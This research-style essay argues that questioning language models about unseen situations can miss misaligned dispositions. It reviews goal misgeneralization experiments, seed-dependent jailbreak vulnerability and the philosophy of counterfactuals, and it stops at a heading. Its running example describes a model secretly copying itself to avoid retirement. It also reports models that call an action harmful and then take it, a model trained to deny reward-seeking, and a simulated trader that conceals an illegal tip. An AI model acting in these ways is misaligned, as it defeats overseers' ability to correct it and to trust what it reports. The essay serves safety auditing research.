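# Misaligned dispositions that only become defined in situations a model has not yet met

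## The problem: asking a model about behaviour it has never shown

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies increasingly let these models run code, send email and edit files as well. Before a company releases a model, its staff and outside auditors try to find out how it will behave, partly by asking it.

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives an illustrative case that an auditor might describe to a model. The model works inside an AI company and can read the staff's messages. It comes across an email and learns that the company will retire it the next day and install a version with more safety training. The model can reach the company's file system and run code, so it could secretly copy itself to escape retirement. The auditor asks whether it would do so.

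Suppose a model has never had the access it would need to copy itself, and when asked whether it would do so, it sincerely answers "I would not". The answer may still be mistaken, just as people misjudge how brave they would be in a fire. It may also be that nothing about the model yet determines whether it would copy itself, in which case there is no fact for the answer to get right or wrong.

Auditors still have a practical reason to ask a model how it would behave in new situations. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet, and that long tasks with tools and several parties take a lot of resources to stage. Asking the model takes fewer, but in their tests the correlation between models' accounts and their behaviour was only 0.04, where 1 would be perfect.

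### Weights, policies and dispositions

A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training adjusts them so that its outputs score better on some measure. *Fine-tuning* trains a working model further, usually on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the measure is a reward. The model acts, a scoring rule adds or deducts points, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely.

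Training produces a *policy*, a mapping from the model's entire input to the probabilities of its possible outputs. In symbols, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces output $y$ given input $x$. The input includes the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and any tool results.

An interview question and the situation it asks about are different inputs. The auditor supplies a question $q$, reads an answer drawn from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)$, and hopes to learn about $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ for some $x$ that the model has never been given. The two don't have to agree by definition, and sometimes they don't. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that several recent models called an action harmful when asked about it, but took it anyway when they resumed the task.

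A *distribution shift* is a change from the kinds of input used in training to other kinds. The auditor is asking how the model will behave after such a shift.

A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes one philosophical view on which believing or desiring something just is having suitable dispositions "across a variety of actual and possible circumstances". On that view, how a model would behave in situations it has not met is part of what it is for the model to want something. Engineers tend to speak of *propensities*, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish from capabilities. For example, a model may know how to help someone build a bioweapon but refuse to do it.

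A *self-report* is any statement a model produces about its own tendencies, goals or behaviour. A self-report is also a *self-prediction* if it concerns what the model would do in a described case and somebody scores it against what the model does.

### Two agents that pursued the wrong goal

People have informally discussed the worry about unseen situations since at least 2016, according to Langosco, Koch and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their study, first circulated in 2021, gave the first experimental demonstrations.

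One of these used CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The researchers trained an agent (a program that chooses the player's moves) with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. Once the agent had learned to finish these levels, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

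The intended goal was to get the coin, but the agent apparently acted on a *proxy* for that goal, "move right". In training, both goals led to the same spot in every level, so they earned the same reward. "Go to the wall" would also have fitted, so the researchers tested it by building an end wall the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept going right. The coin did have some effect on the agent's behaviour, since the agent missed it less often than a policy that ignored the coin would have.

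*Goal misgeneralization* is a failure in which a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend, even though training rewarded the intended one.

The other case came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and was not designed to go wrong. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner bot led the way in the correct order and then dropped out at random, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, losing more and more reward, and scored far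 worse than it would have by moving at random.

The agent's past reward was part of its input throughout, so it had evidence that following the guide was a mistake. The intended behaviour was to notice the first penalty and start exploring alone. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. This loss of skill did little harm, because an agent that does nothing scores around zero, while an agent that competently follows a bad guide can score far below zero.

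The reward was correct in both experiments. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, contrast such failures with *specification gaming*, where the designers reward the wrong thing and the system exploits their error. *Goal Misgeneralization* counts a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it amounts to doing some task well in a given setting, even if the model has no internal representation of the goal and no desire to pursue it. An interviewer who asks a model for its goals may therefore be asking for something the model doesn't store anywhere.

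Neither agent could talk, but language models misgeneralize too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, in which the computer first asks the user for the missing values. Gopher then asked "What's 6?" when given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects these early agents to *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model on one narrow domain, such as harmful advice, makes it broadly misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on behaviour that is right in one context can also produce misconduct in another. For example, telling researchers to keep their data is good advice, but telling a mobile app's developer to keep users' sensitive data may violate those users' privacy.

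### The argument, premise by premise

Call behaviour *misaligned* if it goes against what the developers intended. The case against relying on interviews then runs as follows.

1. Training on a limited range of situations leaves a model's behaviour outside that range open.
2. Some misaligned behaviour is therefore not settled in the model as it stands.
3. A report needs a present fact to report.
4. Asked about a hypothetical case, a model must simulate itself, and it does so unreliably.

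Conclusion: an interview can miss such behaviour even when the model is honest.

Premise 1 has the best support, and Shah and colleagues give the general reason for it. Training selects weights by how well the resulting function scores on the training data. If two sets of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, give functions that both score well there but differ on other inputs, the training data doesn't determine which set training produces. That depends on inductive bias (the kinds of solution that a network and its training method favour) and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

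For example, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then placed it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Because training had never separated colour from shape, the reward did not determine whether the agent should pursue yellow things or lines. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

When the CoinRun researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. But this remedy depends on somebody thinking of the right feature to vary, and a training set holds many features constant. Shah and colleagues mention the absence of a pandemic and of a major world war. They also admit that they built many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples are evidence that goal misgeneralization can happen but little evidence of how often it does.

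Premise 2 is the part of the argument most open to challenge, because its "therefore" does not follow from the experiments. The reward did not determine whether the CoinRun agent would learn to seek the coin or the right-hand side, but by the end of training the agent's weights already sent it right, and anyone who moved the coin that day would have found this out. A tendency like this, fixed in the weights but visible only when a trigger appears, is a *dormant disposition*. The argument depends on *unsettled dispositions*, which are tendencies that the current model does not fix because they depend on details or later changes that are still open. The obvious objection is that a trained network already fixes a response to every possible input, which would seem to make every disposition dormant.

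A defender of premise 2 could make two arguments. First, "You gain access to the file system" describes many different exact inputs, and a model might copy itself on some of them and not on others. Second, the model may be fine-tuned further between the interview and the day it gets access, in which case its weights will differ from those of the model the auditor interviewed.

Premise 3 depends on what counts as a report. We can report a room's temperature today but only forecast tomorrow's. "I would not" appears to be a forecast, though it may also be a resolution. A person's resolution can help bring about the result because the person remembers it and wants to keep to it. A language model on its own carries nothing over from one chat session to the next, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note. Its resolution cannot affect later sessions unless someone gives it a memory, puts the transcript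 into a later input or trains it on what it said.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that to forecast its own behaviour well, a model would have to simulate the scenario, have a good model of itself, and combine the two. This is *self-simulation*, which means working out, internally or in written reasoning, how one would respond. Their copying example shows how much this requires. The questionnaire version states everything relevant in a few sentences. In their version of what a working agent might really receive, the news of the replacement appears in a cheerful email among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and gossip about a rival laboratory, and no sentence mentions an opportunity to copy anything.

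They argue that many different inputs would fit the short description, so an accurate answer would have to spread probabilities over a representative sample of them. The behaviour that matters most may appear only in rare cases, which a simulation could easily leave out. Still, they treat whether a model can do all this as an open empirical question. "Unreliably" in premise 4 describes present models and might not hold for later ones.

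The conclusion doesn't need all four premises. If models simulate themselves badly, that alone means an honest interview can miss things, including behaviour that the weights fully determine. The claims about unsettled behaviour and present facts add a limit that better self-knowledge would not remove.

### Three reasons for a false denial

Say the model answers "I would not", later gains the access, and copies itself. Why was the denial wrong?

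The model may have lied. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, a second model that grades answers. By default the trained model readily admitted to wanting high scores, so they also trained it never to admit this and gave it to auditing teams as an exercise. A model with a flaw deliberately implanted to test detection methods is called a *model organism*. Its denials may not be lies in the full sense. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to deny something may, like an opossum playing dead, only be giving a conditioned response.

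The model may instead not know how it would act. In that case, its weights still determine what it would do, but its answer to the auditor comes from something else, perhaps general ideas about how AI assistants behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give a reason to expect this. A company gathers the text for a model's first round of training before the model exists, so the text contains no record of the model's behaviour, and later training offers little incentive to learn to predict it. They separate ignorance from lying by splitting an auditor's trust into two assumptions: "knowledge", that the model has reliable information about how it would act, and "transmission", that it reliably passes that information on.

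Finally, the model may not yet have had a settled disposition to know about. In that case "I would not" was a guess that later events contradicted, though it was not strictly false when the model said it. Smith and colleagues raise a related doubt about calling a statement deceptive, which requires knowing what the model believes and wants. They think this is difficult at best for current language models, and at worst possibly underdetermined. Their doubt concerns present beliefs and goals, but a model could have definite beliefs today and still have an unsettled disposition about a file system it has never seen.

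The interview transcript looks the same in all three cases. A perfect lie detector would identify only the lie. An auditor who could stage the situation would learn more by running it many times with different details. If the model copied itself in every version, its tendency was settled and the denial came from concealment or ignorance. If it copied itself in only some versions, the question was too coarse to answer with yes or no. But auditors use interviews mostly for situations they cannot stage.

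## How far training fixes behaviour outside its range

Premise 1 holds that training on a limited range of situations leaves a model's behaviour outside that range open. This could be true in a weak sense, where the training data fit several behaviours but the training method may reliably produce just one of them. It could also be true in a strong sense, where the data and the method together still allow several behaviours, so repeating the same training can produce a model that behaves differently. In either case, a finished model's behaviour outside the range can still be definite.

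### Goals that earn the same reward

Suppose developers train an agent to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer labels every training example correctly. The agent could learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies would score perfectly in training. They would give different answers only on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to see, which the engineer can't label correctly.

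The example comes from Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every setting available for training. They prove that if the two goals diverge badly in some other setting, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in the training settings, then it may return one that competently pursues the wrong goal outside them. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because even a million more labels from the same engineer, on the same sort of code, would fit both policies equally well.

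Training for honesty has the same problem, which matters for interviews. Developers can reward true answers only to questions where they can check them. On those questions, an agent that says what its checkers would believe gets as much reward as one that gives its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training does not favour one equally capable agent over another, it cannot guarantee the honest one. This holds even if the checkers make no mistakes during training, as long as they would make some elsewhere.

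An exact tie between two goals is an extreme case, since real training data may contain a few situations that separate them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out when those few are not enough to teach a model the intended goal. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner. Each layout of the maze is a *level*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does clearly worse than the best possible on the intended goal.

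An agent's *return* is the reward it collects over an episode, with later reward counting for less. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are distinguishing. Now compare the best possible policy, $\pi^*$, with a policy $\tilde\pi$ that pursues the proxy everywhere. On non-distinguishing levels $\tilde\pi$ loses nothing, by definition. On distinguishing levels it loses some average amount $d$, which cannot exceed 1. Writing $V$ for average return in training,

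$$V(\pi^*) - V(\tilde\pi) = (1-\alpha)\times 0 + \alpha \times d \;\le\; \alpha.$$

If only 0.1% of training episodes separate the two goals, $\alpha$ is 0.001, and pursuing the wrong goal lowers average return by at most 0.001. An agent that could have averaged 0.900 still averages at least 0.899. If every level after training separates the goals, the agent loses $d$ on average, a thousand times its loss in training.

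Perfect optimization would still select the intended goal, because it would reject a policy that loses even 0.001. But training has finite resources and usually ends with a policy that is only close to the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training may end with any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then one of those policies pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls well short on the intended goal.

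This theorem shows only that training *can* end there. It makes no assumption about inductive bias, so it doesn't show how likely that outcome is. The researchers built three small maze games and varied $\alpha$ from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They first used the standard training method, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. The same was true in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels had few keys and many chests, and test levels had the reverse, so an agent could go wrong by collecting far more keys than it needed. In a third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this, and in CoinRun 2% had been enough. A developer therefore can't assume that a percentage that is safe for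 one task is safe for another.

### Looking for the cases that separate goals

If distinguishing levels are too rare, one remedy is to train on them more often. *Regret* is the gap between the return a policy gets on a level and the best return possible there. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. *Minimax regret* training sets the agent against an adversary, a procedure that selects the levels where the agent's regret is highest. In the calculation above, the average loss from the wrong goal was at most 0.001 because the loss $d$ was averaged over a thousand levels. If an adversary selects only distinguishing levels, the average loss is $d$.

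In theory, minimising worst-case regret solves the problem. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$ loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets in deployment. The guarantee is weaker if the agent sees only part of the level.

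In practice, the adversary has to find and recognize the levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried one method that stores and replays high-regret levels, and another, ACCEL, that also makes edited copies of them. When 1% of levels in the corner game were distinguishing, every version of these methods led to the intended goal, while standard training failed. The best version combined ACCEL with an exact calculation of the highest possible return on each maze. It worked in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

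That exact calculation isn't available for most real tasks. The more realistic versions used the agent's best result on a level as an estimate of the highest possible return. In the keys-and-chests game, agents rarely did well on a distinguishing level by chance, so the estimate was too low and the adversary passed over the levels most needed for training. ACCEL did worse than standard training in this game. The replay method also failed when distinguishing levels were very rare, since it can only replay levels that have already come up. When there were none, the researchers needed a version of ACCEL whose edits could create them.

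The approach also assumes that developers can train on the distinguishing situations and reward the right behaviour in them. For the model that might copy itself to escape retirement, the company would have to create convincing opportunities to escape and score the model's behaviour correctly. It could then also watch what the model does in those situations, and would have less need to interview it. Minimax regret can shrink the set of situations that training leaves out, but premise 1 is about the ones that remain.

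### Chance differences between training runs

When several behaviours fit the training data equally well, chance may determine which one a model learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same BERT weights and were trained on the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small final component that turned BERT's output into a judgement.

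McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the classifier. On a standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Scores ranged from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs that the training data had hardly prepared them for, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words but do not imply each other. McCoy and colleagues think that training had many equally good solutions, so small random differences determined which one each copy learned.

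On similar pairs with a passive sentence, however, all 100 copies scored between 0% and 4%. Something common to all the runs led every copy to make the same mistake. So premise 1 can hold in the weak sense for one kind of input and in the strong sense for another in the same experiment.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is how fast an infected person passes on the disease and $D$ is how many days that person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. The growth rate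 is 0.2 a day if $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, and also if $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 5$. These two epidemics look the same for weeks, but the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 15%.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in large networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random *seed*, the number that determines the random choices in training. The classifiers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions, and a classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. They also trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings associated some professions more closely with women than others.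 The correlation between these associations and real American employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, though all the models did about equally well at the task itself.

### Regularities that the data do not explain

When the training data fit several behaviours, inductive bias can also determine which one a model learns, and it does so in the same way each time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They trained most of the agents again with another object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never pursued, and recorded which it reached first.

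The agents had largely consistent preferences between objects, although nothing in training had rewarded this. The researchers used some of the pairs to give each object a single score for each agent. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Goals from the first round of training also persisted after the second, even when the second did not reward them.

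Brown and Young predicted agents' preferences from their training history alone, by fitting a simple model with 57 parameters to a larger set of 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with one round of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. So a developer who knows the whole training history might predict a good deal of behaviour that the final reward leaves undetermined. Such predictions need care, because the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines followed colour over shape, the opposite of the usual preference among Brown and Young's agents.

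*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines how far undesirable behaviour, such as excessive flattery or unsafe advice, spreads from the subject a language model is fine-tuned on to other subjects. For any given pair of subjects, the relation between how strongly the behaviour appeared in one and in the other followed roughly the same line across model families and sizes, as long as the fine-tuning changed all of the network's layers. If that holds up, developers could estimate, before training a particular model, how far a flaw will spread.

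These results count against the strong sense of premise 1, while the BERT results support it. The difference may be partly due to what the researchers measured, since a model's overall tendency could be predictable even if its response to a particular input is not. Testing this would require training many language models, varying the data and the training run separately, and comparing the models' responses to each input.

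### Which prompts break which model

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 150 models to test whether models with the same data and the same safety training are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Safety researchers usually test one model and treat its weak points as a product of its data and safety training.

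The researchers started with a public collection of models with about one billion parameters each. The models were trained on 25 *data recipes*, which are bodies of text that differ in their sources, filtering and mixture. Each recipe had three models, from *pretraining* runs with different seeds. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. The researchers then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced $25 \times 3 \times 2 = 150$ models.

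Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the share of coherent answers that were not refusals, which gave every model a profile of 3,212 rates. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of models' profiles, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. They also did further training runs with one of the recipes, which they call the main recipe.

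| What the two models share | Correlation, all 25 recipes | Correlation, main recipe |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| The same data and seed, but separate runs | – | 0.844 |
| The same data only | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | – |

Two models from the same pretraining run had almost identical profiles. Using a new run on the same data lowered the correlation between the models' profiles by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three conditions ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes.

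Some requests are easy for any model to refuse, and some jailbreaks work on nearly everything, so any two profiles will agree to some extent, even those of models that share neither data nor run (0.779). On a subset of prompts where the researchers could estimate and remove these common effects, the gap between sharing a run and sharing only data grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

The differences matter to anyone testing a single model. The same type of jailbreak worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that differed in the order of their safety training, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. Using profiles alone, the researchers also matched every model correctly to the other model from its pretraining run, choosing among all 75 runs. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they were still right 98% of the time.

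The seed does not determine the profile, so somebody with the data, the code and the seed could repeat the whole process and still get a model with noticeably different weak points. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, which kept the starting weights and the order of the data the same. The remaining differences came from hardware, software and tiny variations in how graphics processors carry out the same calculation. The repeated runs correlated with the original and with each other at 0.844 on average, much closer to the figure for models that share only data than to the figure for models from one run. Sharing just the starting weights, or just the order of the data, made no detectable difference.

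The data had more influence on how *often* models complied. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in overall compliance to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of the safety training, though these estimates are very uncertain (the range for the data recipe is 12% to 70%). This fits the idea that data can shape a general tendency while the particular cases depend on the run.

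One weakness is that another model judged the answers, and it often missed refusals. It put the average compliance rate at 0.528, but a check of its labels reduced this to 0.278. The gap between sharing a run and sharing only data remained, however, when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. The gap also appeared when the researchers replaced the safety data with other public data.

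Model size is a more serious limit. The largest models in the study have one billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies now release. The gap was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion, which isn't enough to establish a trend. Repeating the study with larger models would take a lot of computation, since a single pretraining run at seven billion parameters took about 15,000 processor-hours in earlier work.

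Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, give some reason to think that larger models might differ less from seed to seed. They compared the word predictions of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models with different seeds grew apart early in training, then the larger ones slowly became more alike again, while the smallest did not. But predictions of rare words ended up further apart than they had been before training began. Greater agreement on ordinary text may therefore not extend to the unusual situations that auditors worry about.

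### From an open training process to a finished model

For small models, then, premise 1 holds even in the strong sense, at least for which prompts a model will refuse. The data, the safety training and the seed left much of this undetermined.

Pretraining had already settled most of how the model would behave outside the range of its safety training. When the researchers gave one pretrained model the same safety training in two different orders, the two resulting models behaved nearly the same on each prompt. Anyone who had tested one could have predicted most of the other's weak points without testing it, so these weak points were dormant dispositions, already present before any prompt revealed them.

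As with the CoinRun agent, premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. Even if the same data could have produced either a model that would copy itself to escape retirement or one that would not, an auditor interviews one particular model and wants to know what that model would do.

The study doesn't rule out defending premise 2 by appealing to later fine-tuning. The paired models differed only in the order of their safety examples, and Chang and colleagues caution that they did not test whether a run stays recognizable after a different kind of fine-tuning.

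Refusing a jailbreak also differs from pursuing a goal. A refusal is a single reply, and a model may comply with one harmful request and refuse another without pursuing any goal. The jailbreaks were a fairly small step outside the training range, since the safety training had included other jailbreaks, whereas access to a company's file system may be entirely new to a model. Brown and Young did study goals, but they trained only one agent for each training history, so their results can't show how much an agent's goals would vary between runs of the same training.

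## Whether there is a fact about what a trained model would do

According to Premise 2, some misaligned behaviour is not settled in the model as it stands. The strongest objection is that once training ends, the weights fix a response to every possible input, including inputs no one has ever supplied. On this view, if a model copies itself the first time it gets the chance, it had that disposition all along.

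### What fixed weights settle

For a single exact input, the objection is right. A model produces one *token* (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at a time and adds each to its input before calculating the probabilities for the next. The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ given input $x$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

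Every factor depends only on the weights $\theta$ and on text. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) notes that the model assigns a probability to every finite continuation. Suppose certain commands would copy the model to another server. Given $x$, the probability of those commands is already a definite number, even if nobody ever calculates it, just as every digit of π is.

This rules out one version of premise 2, on which a disposition doesn't exist until the model meets its trigger. As with the CoinRun agent, a model's response to a situation can already be determined even if the situation is new to it.

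But auditors usually have only a description of the situation, not the exact input, and the company may not have finished building the system.

### One description, many inputs

Call an exact input that fits a description, token by token, a *realization* of it. Suppose the description is "you gain access to the file system and learn that the company will retire you tomorrow", and a researcher has 1,000 realizations. In this invented example, the model never copies itself on 900 of them, does so half the time on 80, and always does so on 20. If all 1,000 are equally likely, the average rate is

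$$\frac{900 \times 0 + 80 \times 0.5 + 20 \times 1}{1000} = \frac{60}{1000} = 6\%.$$

Now suppose the company uses the model only for a kind of work that produces the last 100 realizations. The total is still 60, but it is now out of 100, so the rate is 60%.

Both figures are correct for the same model. If $r(x)$ is the rate on realization $x$ and $m(x)$ is the share of cases in which $x$ comes up, the overall rate is $\sum_x m(x)\,r(x)$. The model's weights determine $r$, but the mix $m$ depends on who uses the model and for what. If half of the cases came from the last 100 realizations, the rate would be 30%. The auditor who asked "Would you copy yourself?" did not specify a mix, so even with all 1,000 rates, the model could not determine which overall rate the auditor wanted.

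Philosophers have met the same difficulty with ordinary objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's proposal that a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases where something strikes it. Each case specifies everything relevant to whether the glass breaks. According to the entry, the objection is that it is extremely hard to say what a proportion of such cases means, since there are infinitely many and some should count for more than others.

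Part of this problem does not arise for language models, because they have a finite set of tokens and a limit on input length, so only finitely many inputs fit a given description. Weighting those inputs equally would still be arbitrary, since many would be odd strings that no user would ever send. The right weights can only come from facts about deployment.

Adding a detail to a description can also reverse the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of somebody who would have won a race if they were an Olympic athlete, would not have won if they also had a broken leg, and would have won even with the broken leg if the other racers were snails. Similarly, a model might leave its files alone when it gets access to them, copy itself when it also reads that its replacement will endanger patients, and leave them alone again when it also sees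 that somebody is logging its commands.

Details such as a question's wording can matter a great deal. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) had two openly available models, Gemma and Qwen, play an automated trader that had acted on an illegal tip. A manager then asked whether it had received non-public information. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was on average 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about it than when she did. But this difference was 59 points for positively framed questions and 8 for negatively framed ones. For Qwen, the corresponding differences were 25 points and 1 point.

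The objector can reply that the question is incomplete. "Is the shop far?" has no answer until somebody says where the journey starts, yet the distance from each starting point is settled. This is a good reply when the auditor can supply the missing information. An auditor with a representative sample of future inputs could ask for the average rate over that sample, and the weights would determine it. Often, though, nobody has such a sample, because future inputs depend on customers the company doesn't have yet.

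The mix also matters less when the rates are similar. If the model never copied itself on any of the 1,000 realizations, the rate would be 0% and "I would not" would be true for every mix. So how much a vague description leaves open depends on how much the rates vary, which only experiments can establish.

### From a probability to an act

On 80 of the realizations, the model copies itself half the time. Even if the auditor specifies one of these realizations exactly, the weights determine only the probability that the model will copy itself. A random draw picks each token, so two runs are identical until their draws differ, even if the model will copy itself in only one of them.

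The people who run a model also choose how to make the draw. One setting is *temperature*, $T$, which changes each token's probability $p_i$ to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the one that begins the misconduct has probability 0.2 at temperature $T = 1$. Its probability is about 0.33 at $T = 2$ and about 0.06 at $T = 0.5$, and it approaches zero as $T$ does. Other sampling settings discard unlikely tokens.

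Shkolnikov measured the effect of sampling settings by giving models a factual record, such as an equipment log, and a yes-or-no question about it. The sampling rule allowed the false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, sometimes even though the model had assigned the true answer a higher probability.

An engineer can make the probability definite again by treating the sampling settings as part of the system. But if the model has a one-half chance of copying itself on some input, it is still unclear whether the claim that it "would" do so is true or false. Claims about what would happen if something were so are called *counterfactuals*, and philosophers' disagreements about them apply directly to this case.

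On Robert Stalnaker's theory, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in the possible world most like ours where its "if" part is true. The model either copies itself in that world or it doesn't, so either "it would" or "it would not" must be true. David Lewis objected that several worlds may be equally similar to ours. If the model copies itself in some of them and not in others, Lewis counts both statements as false. Sampling seems to produce such a tie, since the run where the model copies itself and the run where it doesn't are identical up to the random draw. Stalnaker answered that in a tie it can be indeterminate which statement is true, even though it is true that one or the other holds.

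Some philosophers go further and hold that there is always a full fact about how things would have gone. In *Contra counterfactism*, the philosopher Alan Hájek describes and rejects a version on which such facts are primitive, meaning that nothing more basic makes them true. Even if this view is right, it would not help the auditor, because two exact copies of a model could differ in what they would do on the same input, and examining the weights would not reveal the difference.

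Hájek himself defends the much more sceptical position stated in the title of his *Most Counterfactuals are False*. A 2007 blog post with the same title summarizes his argument in two steps. If something *might not* happen in some case, then it is false that it *would* happen. And any chance of its not happening, however small, makes it true that it might not.

A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the sampling rule discards some tokens, every finite output has some chance of appearing. On Hájek's argument, "it would not copy itself" is then false of any model with the tools to do it, however safe the model is. "It would copy itself" is also false, since there is always some chance that the model does something else. The first step of the argument is controversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but auditors can avoid the dispute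 by asking for a probability instead. The weights and sampling settings determine whether a claim such as "on this input, the chance that it copies itself is 0.5" is true.

Hájek (2014) quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, who thinks the probability of the "then" part, supposing the "if" part is true, determines how sure we should be of a conditional. That probability is enough for auditing. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs and a company runs it a million times, the company should expect about 100 cases. The size of the risk is settled even though it is open which runs will go wrong. So randomness alone gives little support to premise 2.

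### A chatbot playing twenty questions

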